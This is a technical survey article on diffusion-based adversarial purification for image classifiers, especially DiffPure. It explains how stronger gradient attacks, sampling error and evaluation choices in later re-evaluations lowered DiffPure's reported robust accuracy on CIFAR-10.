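# Re-evaluations of DiffPure and Later Diffusion Purifiers

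## How diffusion purification works and how its robustness is measured

Diffusion purification is a defence for image classifiers against adversarial attacks. A purifier adds random noise to each incoming image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (a neural network that turns noise into realistic pictures step by step), and then passes the image to the classifier. This is meant to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known purifier, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. They reported that 70.64% of attacked images still received the right label on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Other researchers have since retested DiffPure with better gradients, other attack settings and stricter rules for counting failures, and have reported figures from the high forties to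 below 20%.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier gives it the wrong label. Tests limit the size of the alteration, usually measured as the largest change to any single colour value in the image (written ℓ∞). On a scale of 0 to 255, tests on CIFAR-10 normally allow a change of 8 (written 8/255), and tests on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, allow 4 (4/255). The attacker may change every value in the image, as long as no change exceeds the limit.

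Clean accuracy is the percentage of unattacked images that a defended classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage that it still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated limit. Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the defence, because a weak attack can fail on images that a stronger one would cause the classifier to mislabel. As Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, an imperfect attack gives only an upper bound on the true value. A lower figure from a legitimate attack therefore replaces a higher one from a weaker attack.

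Whether an attack counts as legitimate depends on what the attacker is allowed to know. Most tests of purifiers assume that the attacker has full access to the classifier and the diffusion model but does not know which random numbers the purifier will draw. An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence.

The main rival to purification is adversarial training, which changes the classifier itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

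min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the permitted change δ that most increases the classifier's error L on an image x with label y. The outer part adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to reduce that error, averaged over the training images. In practice, the developer attacks the training images throughout training and trains the classifier on the results. This usually takes more computation than ordinary training, and the classifier becomes resistant mainly to the type of attack used. Much of a purifier's appeal is that it works with an existing classifier and isn't designed for a particular attack.

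### Noising and denoising

Purification starts with a single formula. Nie and colleagues write the noised image at depth t* as

x(t*) = √α(t*)·x + √(1−α(t*))·ε

where x is the incoming image, ε is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise, and α(t*) is a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises from 0 to 1. At depth 0 the image is unchanged, and at depth 1 almost nothing but noise remains. DiffPure uses a depth of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on ImageNet when it defends against ℓ∞ attacks. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, describe a common noise schedule of 1,000 steps, on which a depth of 0.1 corresponds to about 100 steps. The formula then gives roughly 0.95·x + 0.32·ε.

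The way back has no such shortcut. The purifier removes the noise in many small steps, and each step calls the diffusion model's neural network, s, which estimates how to change the current image so that it becomes more probable at the current noise level. In its simplest form one step is

x ← x + ½β(t)·[x + 2s(x, t)]·Δt + √(β(t)·Δt)·z

where β(t) is the rate at which the schedule adds noise, Δt is the length of the step and z is another fresh draw of noise. Each step therefore removes some noise and puts a little back. After about a hundred of them t reaches 0, and the purifier hands the image to the classifier.

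If the depth t* is too small, the noise leaves the attacker's changes in place, and if it is too large, the noise destroys the features that identify the object. Nie and colleagues prove that as t* grows, the distribution of noised attacked images moves closer to that of noised clean images, but their upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean original also grows. In their experiments, clean accuracy fell from 91.03% at a depth of 0.075 to 89.02% at 0.1, while robust accuracy first rose with depth and then declined. The best depth ranged from 0.075 to 0.15, depending on the type of attack.

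Neither theorem shows that a depth of 0.1 is enough, and a short calculation gives some reason for caution. Diffusion models usually store colour values on a scale from −1 to 1. On that scale, the CIFAR-10 perturbation limit is 0.063, and the noise at depth 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as large. But the attacker can choose the changes to all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image together. If every value changes by the full limit, the noised image shifts by about ten standard deviations of the noise in the direction of the perturbation. The noise alone is not large enough to mask this shift. Whether the shift affects the classifier depends on how the denoising network processes it, which researchers can find out only by attacking the whole system.

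### Attacking through a purifier

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to every colour value in the image, moves each value a small step in the direction that increases the error, and clips any value that has gone past the limit. It then repeats this many times:

x ← Π( x + a·sign ∇L(x, y) )

Here a is the step size and Π is the clipping. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar error values. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture applies only if the attacker has a useful gradient, which is hard to get through a purifier.

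To attack a purifier in this way, the attacker needs the full gradient, which is the exact derivative through the classifier, all the denoising steps and the noising formula. Ordinary backpropagation, the algorithm that computes such derivatives, stores the intermediate results of every network call until it has used them. Memory use therefore grows in proportion to the number of calls, and a hundred calls can exhaust a graphics card's memory. Over that many calls, the derivative can also shrink almost to zero or become extremely large. DiffPure avoided the memory problem by using an adjoint gradient, an estimate obtained by solving a second differential equation.

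Randomness also makes purifiers harder to attack. Every run draws new noise at the start and at each denoising step, so the gradient changes from run to run. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages gradients over several random runs. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues developed it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to fool classifiers with physical objects, including a 3D-printed turtle that a standard ImageNet classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints. Attacks on purifiers average over random purification runs instead of viewpoints, and the combination of PGD and EOT is known as PGD+EOT.

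The averaging takes a lot of computation. Lee and Kim use 200 attack steps with 20 random runs per step, which makes 4,000 purifications for one image. With a hundred denoising steps per purification, that would be 400,000 network calls, not counting the backward pass. This is why tests of purifiers rarely use more than a few hundred images.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) avoids differentiating through the purifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced it for defences with a component that has no usable derivative. The attacker runs the real component on the forward pass but replaces it with a simpler differentiable function on the backward pass. For purifiers, the replacement is usually the identity function, because a purified image looks much like the original. The attacker then computes the classifier's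 gradient at the purified image and applies it directly to the input. This gradient is only approximate, so the attack usually needs more steps.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that researchers can use to test a defence without tuning anything. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, a third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original publication for 48 of 49 deterministic models, and the gap exceeded ten points for 13 of them. The robust accuracy of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

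Randomised defences need a different version of AutoAttack, so the choice of version matters for a purifier, which is random on every run. For these defences, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each step. They also leave out the attack that looks for the smallest change, because an image that only just crosses the boundary between two labels can easily cross back when the random numbers change.

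### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence scores well against all the gradient-based attacks above because the attacker's gradients are useless or wrong, even though adversarial examples still exist within the limit. Athalye et al. (2018) distinguished three causes: the gradient may be missing or incorrect, for instance because of numerical errors; it may depend on randomness that the attacker has not averaged out; or it may vanish or explode in a very long computation. A diffusion purifier's computation is random and very long by design, and numerical errors over a hundred steps can also make its gradient incorrect.

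They examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. One of the seven, PixelDefend, was an early purifier that used a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one before classification. Its developers had claimed 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and had dismissed an attack through the entire system, citing vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. An attack using BPDA reduced that accuracy to 9%.

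Another of the seven defences randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers thought it computationally impossible to attack over so many random choices. EOT reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs. In both cases the developers had treated the difficulty of computing an attack as evidence of robustness. Athalye and colleagues reject that reasoning, arguing that a defence is not more robust just because it takes ten times as long to attack.

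The same paper lists five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than a repeated one.
- An attack without access to the model's internals does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients do not.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of the five signs of masking and still depend on it. Researchers had come to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence did not. The signs do not cover every case, and masking often accounts for the apparent robustness of defences that inject random noise. A purifier that shows none of the signs may therefore still fail against a better attack.

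In 2022, Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine defences that do extra computation on each test image, several of them purifiers, and found the same pattern. The published robust accuracy was too high for all nine, and for four it fell by more than half. Four of the nine made an already robust classifier weaker, and none improved significantly on defences that stay fixed after training.

The purifier most similar to DiffPure in that study was published by Yoon and colleagues in 2021. It added noise to the image, removed it in ten steps with a network similar to a diffusion model's, and averaged the classifier's output over ten such runs. Yoon and colleagues reported 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with BPDA, which approximates gradients, as the strongest attack. Croce and colleagues observed that this approximation was unnecessary because every operation in the purifier was differentiable.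 They computed the real gradient, averaged it over 200 random runs, and measured 33.7% robust accuracy.

That is still better than the bare classifier, which scored 0% under attack, but it is far below the roughly 63% scored by the strongest adversarially trained classifiers in the same study. The purifier also took 176 times as long as the bare classifier to classify an image. Croce and colleagues recommend attacking the full defence through its real gradients wherever possible, using BPDA where those gradients fail, and either averaging over the randomness or fixing it during each attack step. This was feasible with ten denoising steps but much harder with DiffPure's hundred or so.

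### Sampling error

Because each attacked image costs so much computation, researchers estimate robust accuracy on a small sample. Nie and colleagues used 512 random images from the test set, and some tests use 256. The choice of images alone then moves the result up or down. If the true robust accuracy is p and the sample holds n images, the standard error is

√( p(1−p) / n )

When measured accuracy is near 50%, its standard error is √(0.25/512), or 2.2 percentage points, on 512 images and 3.1 points on 256. The usual 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, which is 4.3 points for 512 images and 6.1 for 256.

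Comparisons between papers are less certain still, because both figures have sampling error. If two groups each measure robust accuracy near 50% on their own 512 images, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points, so a gap of less than about six points could easily come from the choice of images. With 256 images each, that threshold rises to nearly nine points.

Comparisons are much more precise when the tests use the same images. If one attack breaks every image that another breaks, plus another 5% of the 512 test images, the standard error of that five-point difference is only about one percentage point.

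The plus-or-minus figures in papers usually leave out the sampling error that comes from the choice of test images. Lee and Kim, for example, give the standard deviation over five runs on the same 512 images, which reflects the randomness of the attack and the purifier. Nie and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 70.64% ± 0.39, but the sampling error at that level is about 2.0 points. They did check that the robust accuracy of most competing defences changed little between the 512 images and the whole test set, which makes it less likely that the sample was unusually easy. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error, but it would not correct for a weak attack, which overstates robustness regardless of sample size.

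## What DiffPure reported in 2022 and how it was tested

Nie and colleagues presented DiffPure at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning, together with a method for attacking it. Earlier developers of purifiers had mostly avoided attacks that compute gradients through the purifier, because these took too much memory. Some used only gradient-free attacks and others used approximate gradients, which made their results hard to compare with those for adversarial training. Nie and colleagues attacked the purifier and classifier as one system, with the same AutoAttack ensemble used on adversarially trained classifiers. They also published their code, so others could see what the attack computed.

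### The test protocol

The main tests use the usual ℓ∞ limits for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Nie and colleagues used only 512 images from each test set because purification is slow. On their graphics card, purifying and classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 10.56 seconds, 190 times as long as classification alone. The CIFAR-10 sample was slightly easier than the full test set. Ten of the eleven adversarially trained classifiers in the comparison scored higher on the sample, and the average difference across all eleven was 1.2 points. This hardly affects comparisons on the same images, but it suggests that DiffPure's figure may be about a point too high.

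Because DiffPure is random, Nie and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences and averaged each gradient over 20 purifications. They chose 20 after trying smaller numbers. Robust accuracy stopped falling at 5 purifications against ℓ∞ attacks and at 20 against an attack that slightly warps the image. Averaging reduces random error in the gradient, but not error that recurs in every run.

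The DiffPure paper also used the standard version of AutoAttack, which had turned out stronger in a few cases, and reported whichever robust accuracy was lower. In NVIDIA's released attack script, *eval_sde_adv.py* (2022), gradient averaging applies only to the version for randomised defences, so the standard version followed the gradient of a single random purification at each step. Taking the lower of the two accuracies is also more lenient than counting an image as broken when either version breaks it, because the two versions may break different images.

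Each call to the defended model in that script purifies the image once and classifies the result. AutoAttack decides from a single call whether an attacked image has fooled the classifier. DiffPure's robust accuracy therefore follows the single-purification rule, which counts the result of purifying the final attacked image once. In *AutoAttackFix*, a modified version of the attack code, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute AutoAttack's poor performance on random models to this reliance on a single result. During the search, the attack may keep an image that fooled the classifier once by luck, even though the next purification would restore the right label.

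To reproduce the published CIFAR-10 figures, Nie and colleagues recommend averaging over three random seeds and eight groups of images.

### Reported robust accuracy

The table compares DiffPure with the best adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture that used no extra training data. WideResNet-70-16 is a larger version of WideResNet-28-10, and DeiT-S is a vision transformer. All figures are percentages.

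| Test | Classifier | DiffPure, clean accuracy | DiffPure, robust accuracy | Best adversarially trained rival, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02 | 70.64 | 65.24 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 90.07 | 71.29 | 66.60 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 67.79 | 40.93 | 37.89 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 71.16 | 44.39 | 39.25 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | DeiT-S | 73.63 | 43.18 | 35.50 |

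On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues also compared DiffPure with adversarially trained classifiers that used extra data. The best of these scored 68.56%, below DiffPure. DiffPure's lead on ImageNet is least certain for ResNet-50, where it was three points ahead but its result varied by about two points between runs. The competing figure for DeiT-S comes from another paper, so it wasn't measured on the same images. Nie and colleagues also claimed that DiffPure resists types of attack that adversarially trained classifiers are not trained to resist, and that combining it with such classifiers makes them more robust.

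The DiffPure paper compared its method with earlier purifiers using BPDA with EOT, the attack that most of those purifiers' developers had used. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.40% at a depth of 0.1 and 77.43% at 0.075. The next best purifier, published by Yoon and colleagues in 2021, scored 70.01%. Croce and colleagues had already cut its robust accuracy to 33.7% by using its real gradients, so a high score under BPDA is weak evidence of robustness.

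DiffPure reported robust accuracy of 81.40% under a BPDA attack and 70.64% under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients. The two attacks differ in other respects, but the drop of nearly eleven points suggests that a gradient through the purifier gives an attacker useful information that BPDA discards. How close 70.64% was to the true robust accuracy depended on how accurate that gradient was.

### The adjoint gradient

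With very small steps, denoising approaches a stochastic differential equation, which describes how the image changes from moment to moment under a predictable push and random noise. Li, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Gradients for Stochastic Differential Equations*, showed how to find the gradient of such a process by solving a second equation backwards from the end. Applied to DiffPure, the method has four steps:

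1. The attacker runs the purifier as usual and keeps only the purified image and the means to reproduce the noise. In the method of Li and colleagues, a single random seed is enough.
2. Ordinary backpropagation through the classifier gives g, the gradient of the error with respect to the purified image.
3. The attacker solves the denoising equation in reverse, from depth 0 back up to t*, with the same noise. The image x and the gradient g change together at every step.
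4. Multiplying g by √α(t*), about 0.95 at a depth of 0.1, carries it back through the noising formula to the input image.

With the simplest solver, one update in the third step is

x ← x − ½β(t)·[x + 2s(x, t)]·Δt − √(β(t)·Δt)·z

g ← g + ½β(t)·[g + 2J(x, t)ᵀg]·Δt

The first line approximately undoes one denoising step, using the same noise z. In the second line, J is the matrix of derivatives of the network's output s with respect to the image. One backward pass through the network gives the product Jᵀg directly, without building J. The second line has no noise term because the amount of noise DiffPure adds depends on the depth and not on the image.

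At any moment the attacker needs to store only the current image, the current gradient and the intermediate results of one network call, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps. But Li and colleagues' method takes somewhat more time because it has to reconstruct the noise.

The drawback is that the second equation describes an ideal process with infinitely small steps, while the purifier under attack takes about a hundred finite steps. The exact derivative of one of those steps has the same form as the second line above, but with J evaluated at the image and depth where the denoising step began, whereas the adjoint method evaluates J where the step ended. *Discretize-Optimize vs. Optimize-Discretize for Time-Series Regression and Continuous Normalizing Flows* (2020) describes this mismatch for the simplest solver.

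The reconstructed image is also slightly wrong. As an illustration, suppose a step increases a value by 10%, from 100 to 110. The reverse step subtracts 10% of 110, which gives 99. After a hundred such steps forwards and a hundred back, the original 100 would return as about 37. If each step changed the value by only 1%, it would return as about 99, so the error depends strongly on the amount of change in each step. The attacker calculates J from the wrong image, so the error passes into the gradient.

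Li and colleagues prove that their gradient converges to the correct one as the step size shrinks to zero, but this does not establish how accurate it is at any particular step size. Researchers had described the problem before DiffPure. *ANODE* (2019) warns that the adjoint method can give incorrect gradients and that solving the equations backwards can be numerically unstable. *Efficient and Accurate Gradients for Neural SDEs* (2021) calls the mismatch between the forward and backward passes the "typical greatest limitation" of adjoint methods, and removes it with a solver whose steps can be reversed exactly. DiffPure used the simple Euler–Maruyama solver, which lacks this property.

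*Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026) explains that an incorrect gradient of this kind need not be the gradient of any single quantity. An attack that follows it may therefore fail to increase the classifier's error steadily, even after many steps.

Nie and colleagues acknowledged that their method depends on the accuracy of the stochastic differential equation (SDE) solver, writing that the adjoint gradient closely matches its true value "if the SDE solver has a small numerical error". They used a step size of 0.001 and reported that robust accuracy barely changed when they reduced the step size to 0.0001. This is some evidence for the method, since a smaller step should reduce the solver error. But they gave no figures for this test, and it would not reveal any fault in the attack that persists at every step size.

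They also compared the adjoint gradient with an exact formula in a simple case. Instead of images, they purified single numbers from a Gaussian distribution, for which the gradient is

σ₀²·√α(t*) / ( 1 − α(t*) + σ₀²·α(t*) )

where σ₀² is the variance of the clean data. The error of the adjoint gradient fell steadily as the steps became smaller. This confirms that the method works in principle. It does little to show how large the error is on real images, because the test replaces the neural network with a simple exact formula and has one dimension where a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

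Nie and colleagues call the gradient they computed with the adjoint method a full gradient. *ADBM* (2024), a later paper on purification, calls it approximate, and Lee and Kim compared it in 2023 with gradients from a shortened denoising process. Memory limits did not make the adjoint method necessary, because intermediate results can be recomputed as needed. The survey *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) finds that differentiating the solver's finite steps with this kind of recomputation is a good compromise in most practical settings.

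### Checks for gradient masking

Nie and colleagues also checked whether poor gradients were making their attack fail. They ran Square Attack, the random search in the standard AutoAttack ensemble, on its own. DiffPure scored 85.42% on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.64% under the full ensemble. They concluded that this directly showed "DiffPure's insensitivity to gradient masking".

Square Attack did no better than the gradient-based attacks, but this doesn't rule out gradient masking. A better result would have been one of the five warning signs of masking, but masking can be present without any of them. Square Attack is also poorly suited to a random defence. It tries a change and keeps it if the classifier's output gets worse, but the output can get worse simply because the purifier drew different noise. The version of AutoAttack for randomised defences leaves out Square Attack.

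Another experiment compared an attack on the whole system with an attack on the diffusion model alone, which was designed only to make the purified image differ from the input. Both attacks used the same version of PGD and averaged 20 gradients at each step. Robust accuracy was 75.91% under the attack on the whole system and 85.04% under the attack on the diffusion model, so the adjoint gradient evidently carried some useful information about the classifier. An attack with a more accurate gradient could still make the system misclassify many more images.

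### The divergence theorem

Nie and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect purification to work. Let p(t) be the distribution of clean images after noising to depth t, and q(t) the distribution of attacked images after the same noising. They compare the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Under mild smoothness conditions,

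dD/dt = −½β(t)·F ≤ 0

where F is another measure of the difference between the distributions, the Fisher divergence, which is zero only when they are the same. The divergence therefore keeps falling with depth until clean and attacked images have the same distribution.

This holds for whole populations of images, but an attacker needs to change only one. If images were points spread evenly around a circle, with a boundary between two labels, an attacker could move every point a short distance clockwise and the points would still be spread evenly. The divergence between the original and shifted distributions would be zero before any noise was added, yet every point that crossed the boundary would get the wrong label.

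The same divergence can be calculated for a single image and its attacked copy. After noising, each is a Gaussian cloud around a slightly different centre, and for a perturbation δ the divergence is

D = α(t)·‖δ‖² / ( 2(1 − α(t)) )

At DiffPure's depth of 0.1, the largest permitted perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image shifts the noised image by about ten standard deviations, which gives a D of about 52. D falls with depth, as the theorem requires, but the purifier would need a depth of about 0.5 to reduce D to 0.5, which corresponds to a shift of one standard deviation. At that depth, the noised image would be roughly 0.28·x + 0.96·ε, with most of the picture lost in noise.

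A small divergence for each image would be a guarantee, because neither denoising nor classification can make two distributions easier to tell apart. A large divergence doesn't prove that an attack will succeed, but it means the theorem guarantees no protection at the depth DiffPure uses. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of attacked images, while an adaptive attacker tailors each perturbation to the purifier.

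The other theorem limits the distance between the purified image and the clean original. With high probability,

‖purified − clean‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(1/α(t*) − 1)·C₁ + C₂(t*)

where C₁ depends mainly on the number of colour values and C₂ on the size of the network's output. The first term is the full size of the perturbation and the others are never negative, so the bound can't show that purification removes any of it. On CIFAR-10 the largest permitted perturbation has a length of about 3.5, while the middle term alone is more than 26 at a depth of 0.1. The bound is lowest at depth zero, where there is no purification at all.

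### Random and deterministic denoising

DiffPure's diffusion model normally adds fresh noise at every denoising step, but it can also denoise deterministically by following an ordinary differential equation that gives the same distribution of images at each noise level. Nie and colleagues tested the deterministic method on CIFAR-10 with the same amount of initial noise. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 89.02% to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. The initial noise was random in both cases, so the difference came from the denoising.

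The DiffPure paper hypothesizes that deterministic denoising is more vulnerable to adaptive attacks because it introduces much less randomness. Fresh noise at each step might help remove the perturbation, or it might only mask the gradient by making it vary too much from run to run. Robust accuracy under a single type of attack doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

Randomness alone was not enough for high robust accuracy. Nie and colleagues tried Langevin sampling, a method similar to those in earlier purifiers, which takes random steps but uses the diffusion model only at its lowest noise level. Its robust accuracy was 38.54%, even after they tuned its settings. They suggest that a network used only at that level handles noisy or perturbed images poorly. Adding more randomness to DiffPure by varying the noising depth from run to run had no clear effect on robust accuracy, which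 was 72.14% with a small variation and 69.21% with a larger one, but it made the results less consistent between runs.

The deterministic version scored 39.86%, far below the 65.24% of the best adversarially trained classifier of the same size. If fresh noise protected DiffPure mainly by weakening the attack, a better attack could also lower DiffPure's score below that of adversarial training.

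## Lee and Kim's 2023 test with a shortened denoising process

In 2023, a year after DiffPure was published, Lee and Kim of POSTECH in South Korea developed a stronger attack on it. They replaced the adjoint gradient with the exact gradient of a shortened denoising process. Under this attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46.84%, almost 24 points below the published figure. Lee and Kim also checked whether AutoAttack and BPDA, which most developers of purifiers had relied on, were the strongest attacks available.

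### The surrogate gradient

DiffPure removes its noise in about a hundred small steps, but a diffusion model can remove the same amount in fewer, larger ones. At any noise level, the network can estimate the noise ε̂ in the current image x. Subtracting it gives an estimate of the clean image,

x̂ = ( x − √(1−α)·ε̂ ) / √α

and the purifier can then move to a lower noise level by mixing this estimate with less noise:

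x ← √α′·x̂ + √(1−α′−σ²)·ε̂ + σ·z

Here α belongs to the current noise level and α′ to the new one, z is a fresh draw of noise, and σ sets how much of the remaining noise is fresh. If σ is zero, the denoising is deterministic. The two noise levels don't have to be adjacent, so a purifier can skip most of the schedule. Each long jump relies on a single estimate of the clean image, which makes the result less accurate.

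For their attack on DiffPure, Lee and Kim kept the depth at 0.1 and increased the step size from 0.001 to 0.005, which cut the denoising from 100 steps to 20. Their graphics card had 40 gigabytes of memory, enough to store the intermediate results of at most 20 steps, so they could compute the gradient of the short purifier, called the surrogate gradient, by ordinary backpropagation. They used the short purifier only to find a perturbation. To test whether the attack succeeded, they purified the attacked image with all 100 steps and then classified it.

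The surrogate attack computes an exact gradient through a shortened version of the purifier, whereas the adjoint method approximates the gradient through the full one. Following the surrogate gradient increases the classifier's error after the short purification, but the resulting perturbation may still fail against the full purifier. Such failures can only make DiffPure look more robust than it is, so the accuracy measured under this attack remains an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. Lee and Kim note that using fewer steps may also help the attack by reducing the randomness that builds up during denoising.

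### Adjoint and surrogate gradients compared

Lee and Kim ran PGD for 200 steps and averaged 20 gradients at each step. They used a fixed random sample of 512 CIFAR-10 test images, the WideResNet-28-10 classifier and the usual limit of 8/255, and averaged the results over five runs. DiffPure scored 74.38% when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when it used surrogate gradients.

Lee and Kim measured the 74.38% themselves, whereas the robust accuracy that Nie and colleagues published came from AutoAttack. The 74.38% is close to the 75.91% that Nie and colleagues had obtained with a similar attack and adjoint gradients, so Lee and Kim seem to have reproduced the original method correctly. Lee and Kim's two measurements used the same purifier and the same PGD+EOT attack, so the 27.5-point gap between them, which is far too large to be sampling error, comes from the gradient.

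They repeated the attack with even shorter surrogates. The numbers of steps in this table follow from the depth of 0.1.

| Gradient | Step size in the attack | Denoising steps in the attack | DiffPure's robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 0.001 | 100 | 74.38 |
| Surrogate | 0.005 | 20 | 46.84 |
| Surrogate | 0.010 | 10 | 50.12 |
| Surrogate | 0.025 | 4 | 62.93 |

A surrogate with only four steps produced a much stronger attack than the adjoint gradient. Going from four steps to ten lowered robust accuracy by 12.8 points, and going from ten to twenty lowered it by another 3.3. This suggests that a gradient through all hundred steps might lower it a little further, but the trend doesn't always hold. When Lee and Kim doubled the noising from 100 steps of the schedule to 200, adding denoising steps to the attack could weaken it.

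The surrogate doesn't have to use the same kind of denoising as the defence. In a separate experiment with 100 noising steps, matching the defence helped the attacker by only two or three points. A purifier with random denoising scored 44.77% against a random surrogate and 46.68% against a deterministic one. A deterministic purifier scored 37.15% against a deterministic surrogate and 40.51% against a random one.

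The comparison on DiffPure does not show how much of the gap came from the adjoint method itself, because the two gradients also differed in the number of steps and the amount of fresh noise.

### The deterministic version

Lee and Kim separated these factors by attacking a deterministic version of DiffPure. They used a step size of 0.01, which required only ten denoising steps, few enough for the full gradient to fit in memory.

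This purifier's robust accuracy was 70.47% when attacked with adjoint gradients and 35.96% with the full gradient. The purifier and its step size were the same, and only the method of computing the gradient changed. An attacker using the adjoint method would therefore have overestimated robust accuracy by at least 34.5 points.

A surrogate with four steps gave 36.41%, less than half a point from the full gradient's result and well within the variation between runs. It may be a worse substitute under DiffPure's usual random denoising, where a four-step surrogate was 16 points weaker than one with twenty steps.

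The test may also exaggerate the adjoint method's error in the original evaluation. Its steps were ten times as large as those Nie and colleagues used, and their own one-dimensional test had shown that the error grows with step size.

Nie and colleagues had already attacked a deterministic version with adjoint gradients and got 39.86% rather than 70.47%. Lee and Kim do not discuss this difference of more than 30 points, and there seems to be no published explanation. The tests differed in at least two ways. Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack instead of PGD+EOT, and a step size of 0.001 instead of 0.01. The step size is the more likely reason, because Lee and Kim generally found AutoAttack weaker than PGD+EOT for both deterministic and random denoising.

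If step size is the reason, the adjoint gradient was fairly accurate for the deterministic version when the steps were small. But the random version of DiffPure scored 74.38% against adjoint gradients at the same small step size, and that high score would then need another explanation, perhaps related to the fresh noise.

*Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) instead criticises Nie and colleagues for computing each gradient with a single call to the adjoint method, and reports that AutoAttack becomes stronger with several calls. This would make sense if each call covered only part of the denoising, since errors in the reconstructed image would build up over fewer steps.

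The adjoint method also made SODEF, a defence that does not use diffusion, look more robust than it was. SODEF passes the classifier's internal features through a differential equation designed to pull slightly altered inputs back to a stable point. Without SODEF, the underlying classifier scored 53.69% against AutoAttack. With SODEF, it scored 57.76% when the attacker used adjoint gradients, but when Lee and Kim used direct backpropagation it scored 49.28%, which is lower than without it.

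### AutoAttack and PGD+EOT

Lee and Kim then ran AutoAttack with the same surrogate gradients. DiffPure scored 63.60%, nearly 17 points higher than under PGD+EOT. The table compares these results with the two obtained using adjoint gradients. Nie and colleagues published the 70.64% figure, and the others are Lee and Kim's.

| Gradient | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Robust accuracy under PGD+EOT (%) |
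|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 70.64 | 74.38 |
| Surrogate | 63.60 | 46.84 |

Neither change alone accounts for the full drop. Better gradients lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack by only seven points, and switching to PGD+EOT while keeping the adjoint gradient did not lower robust accuracy. The comparison with 70.64% is approximate because Nie and colleagues used a different sample of images. They also reported the lower result from two versions of AutoAttack, while Lee and Kim used only the version for randomised defences.

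AutoAttack was also the weaker attack on the earlier purifier by Yoon and colleagues, which scored 59.53% under AutoAttack and 33.48% under PGD+EOT. This purifier uses at most eight steps, so Lee and Kim could compute its full gradient. Croce and colleagues had independently measured 33.7% a year earlier, and the close match supports the reliability of both tests.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, trace the weakness to AutoAttack's reliance on a single purification when it selects its final image. If the classifier mislabels an image after 3% of purifications, an attack that tries a hundred such candidates has a 95% chance of getting at least one wrong label, and it may then store that candidate as a success. Plain PGD has no such selection rule and follows the averaged gradient for the full number of steps, whatever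 labels the classifier returns.

Liu and colleagues changed AutoAttack so that it evaluates each candidate 20 times and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 62.11% with the original AutoAttack to 56.25% with the modified one, almost the same as the 55.96% they measured with PGD+EOT. For two purifiers that used a smaller diffusion model, the modification lowered robust accuracy by about ten points, to slightly below the PGD+EOT results. The original AutoAttack therefore searched well enough but selected candidates poorly. The modified version took nearly 25 hours on one of these purifiers, five times as long as PGD+EOT.

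The selection rule may not explain the whole gap that Lee and Kim found. They ran AutoAttack for 100 steps and PGD for 200, which gave PGD an advantage, and their gap was nearly three times as large as the one Liu and colleagues found for DiffPure. Still, randomness seems to be a large part of the cause. The gap widened as Lee and Kim added more noise, and it reversed for adversarially trained classifiers, which are deterministic, with AutoAttack giving a lower robust accuracy than PGD for every one they listed.

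### Why BPDA works badly on diffusion purifiers

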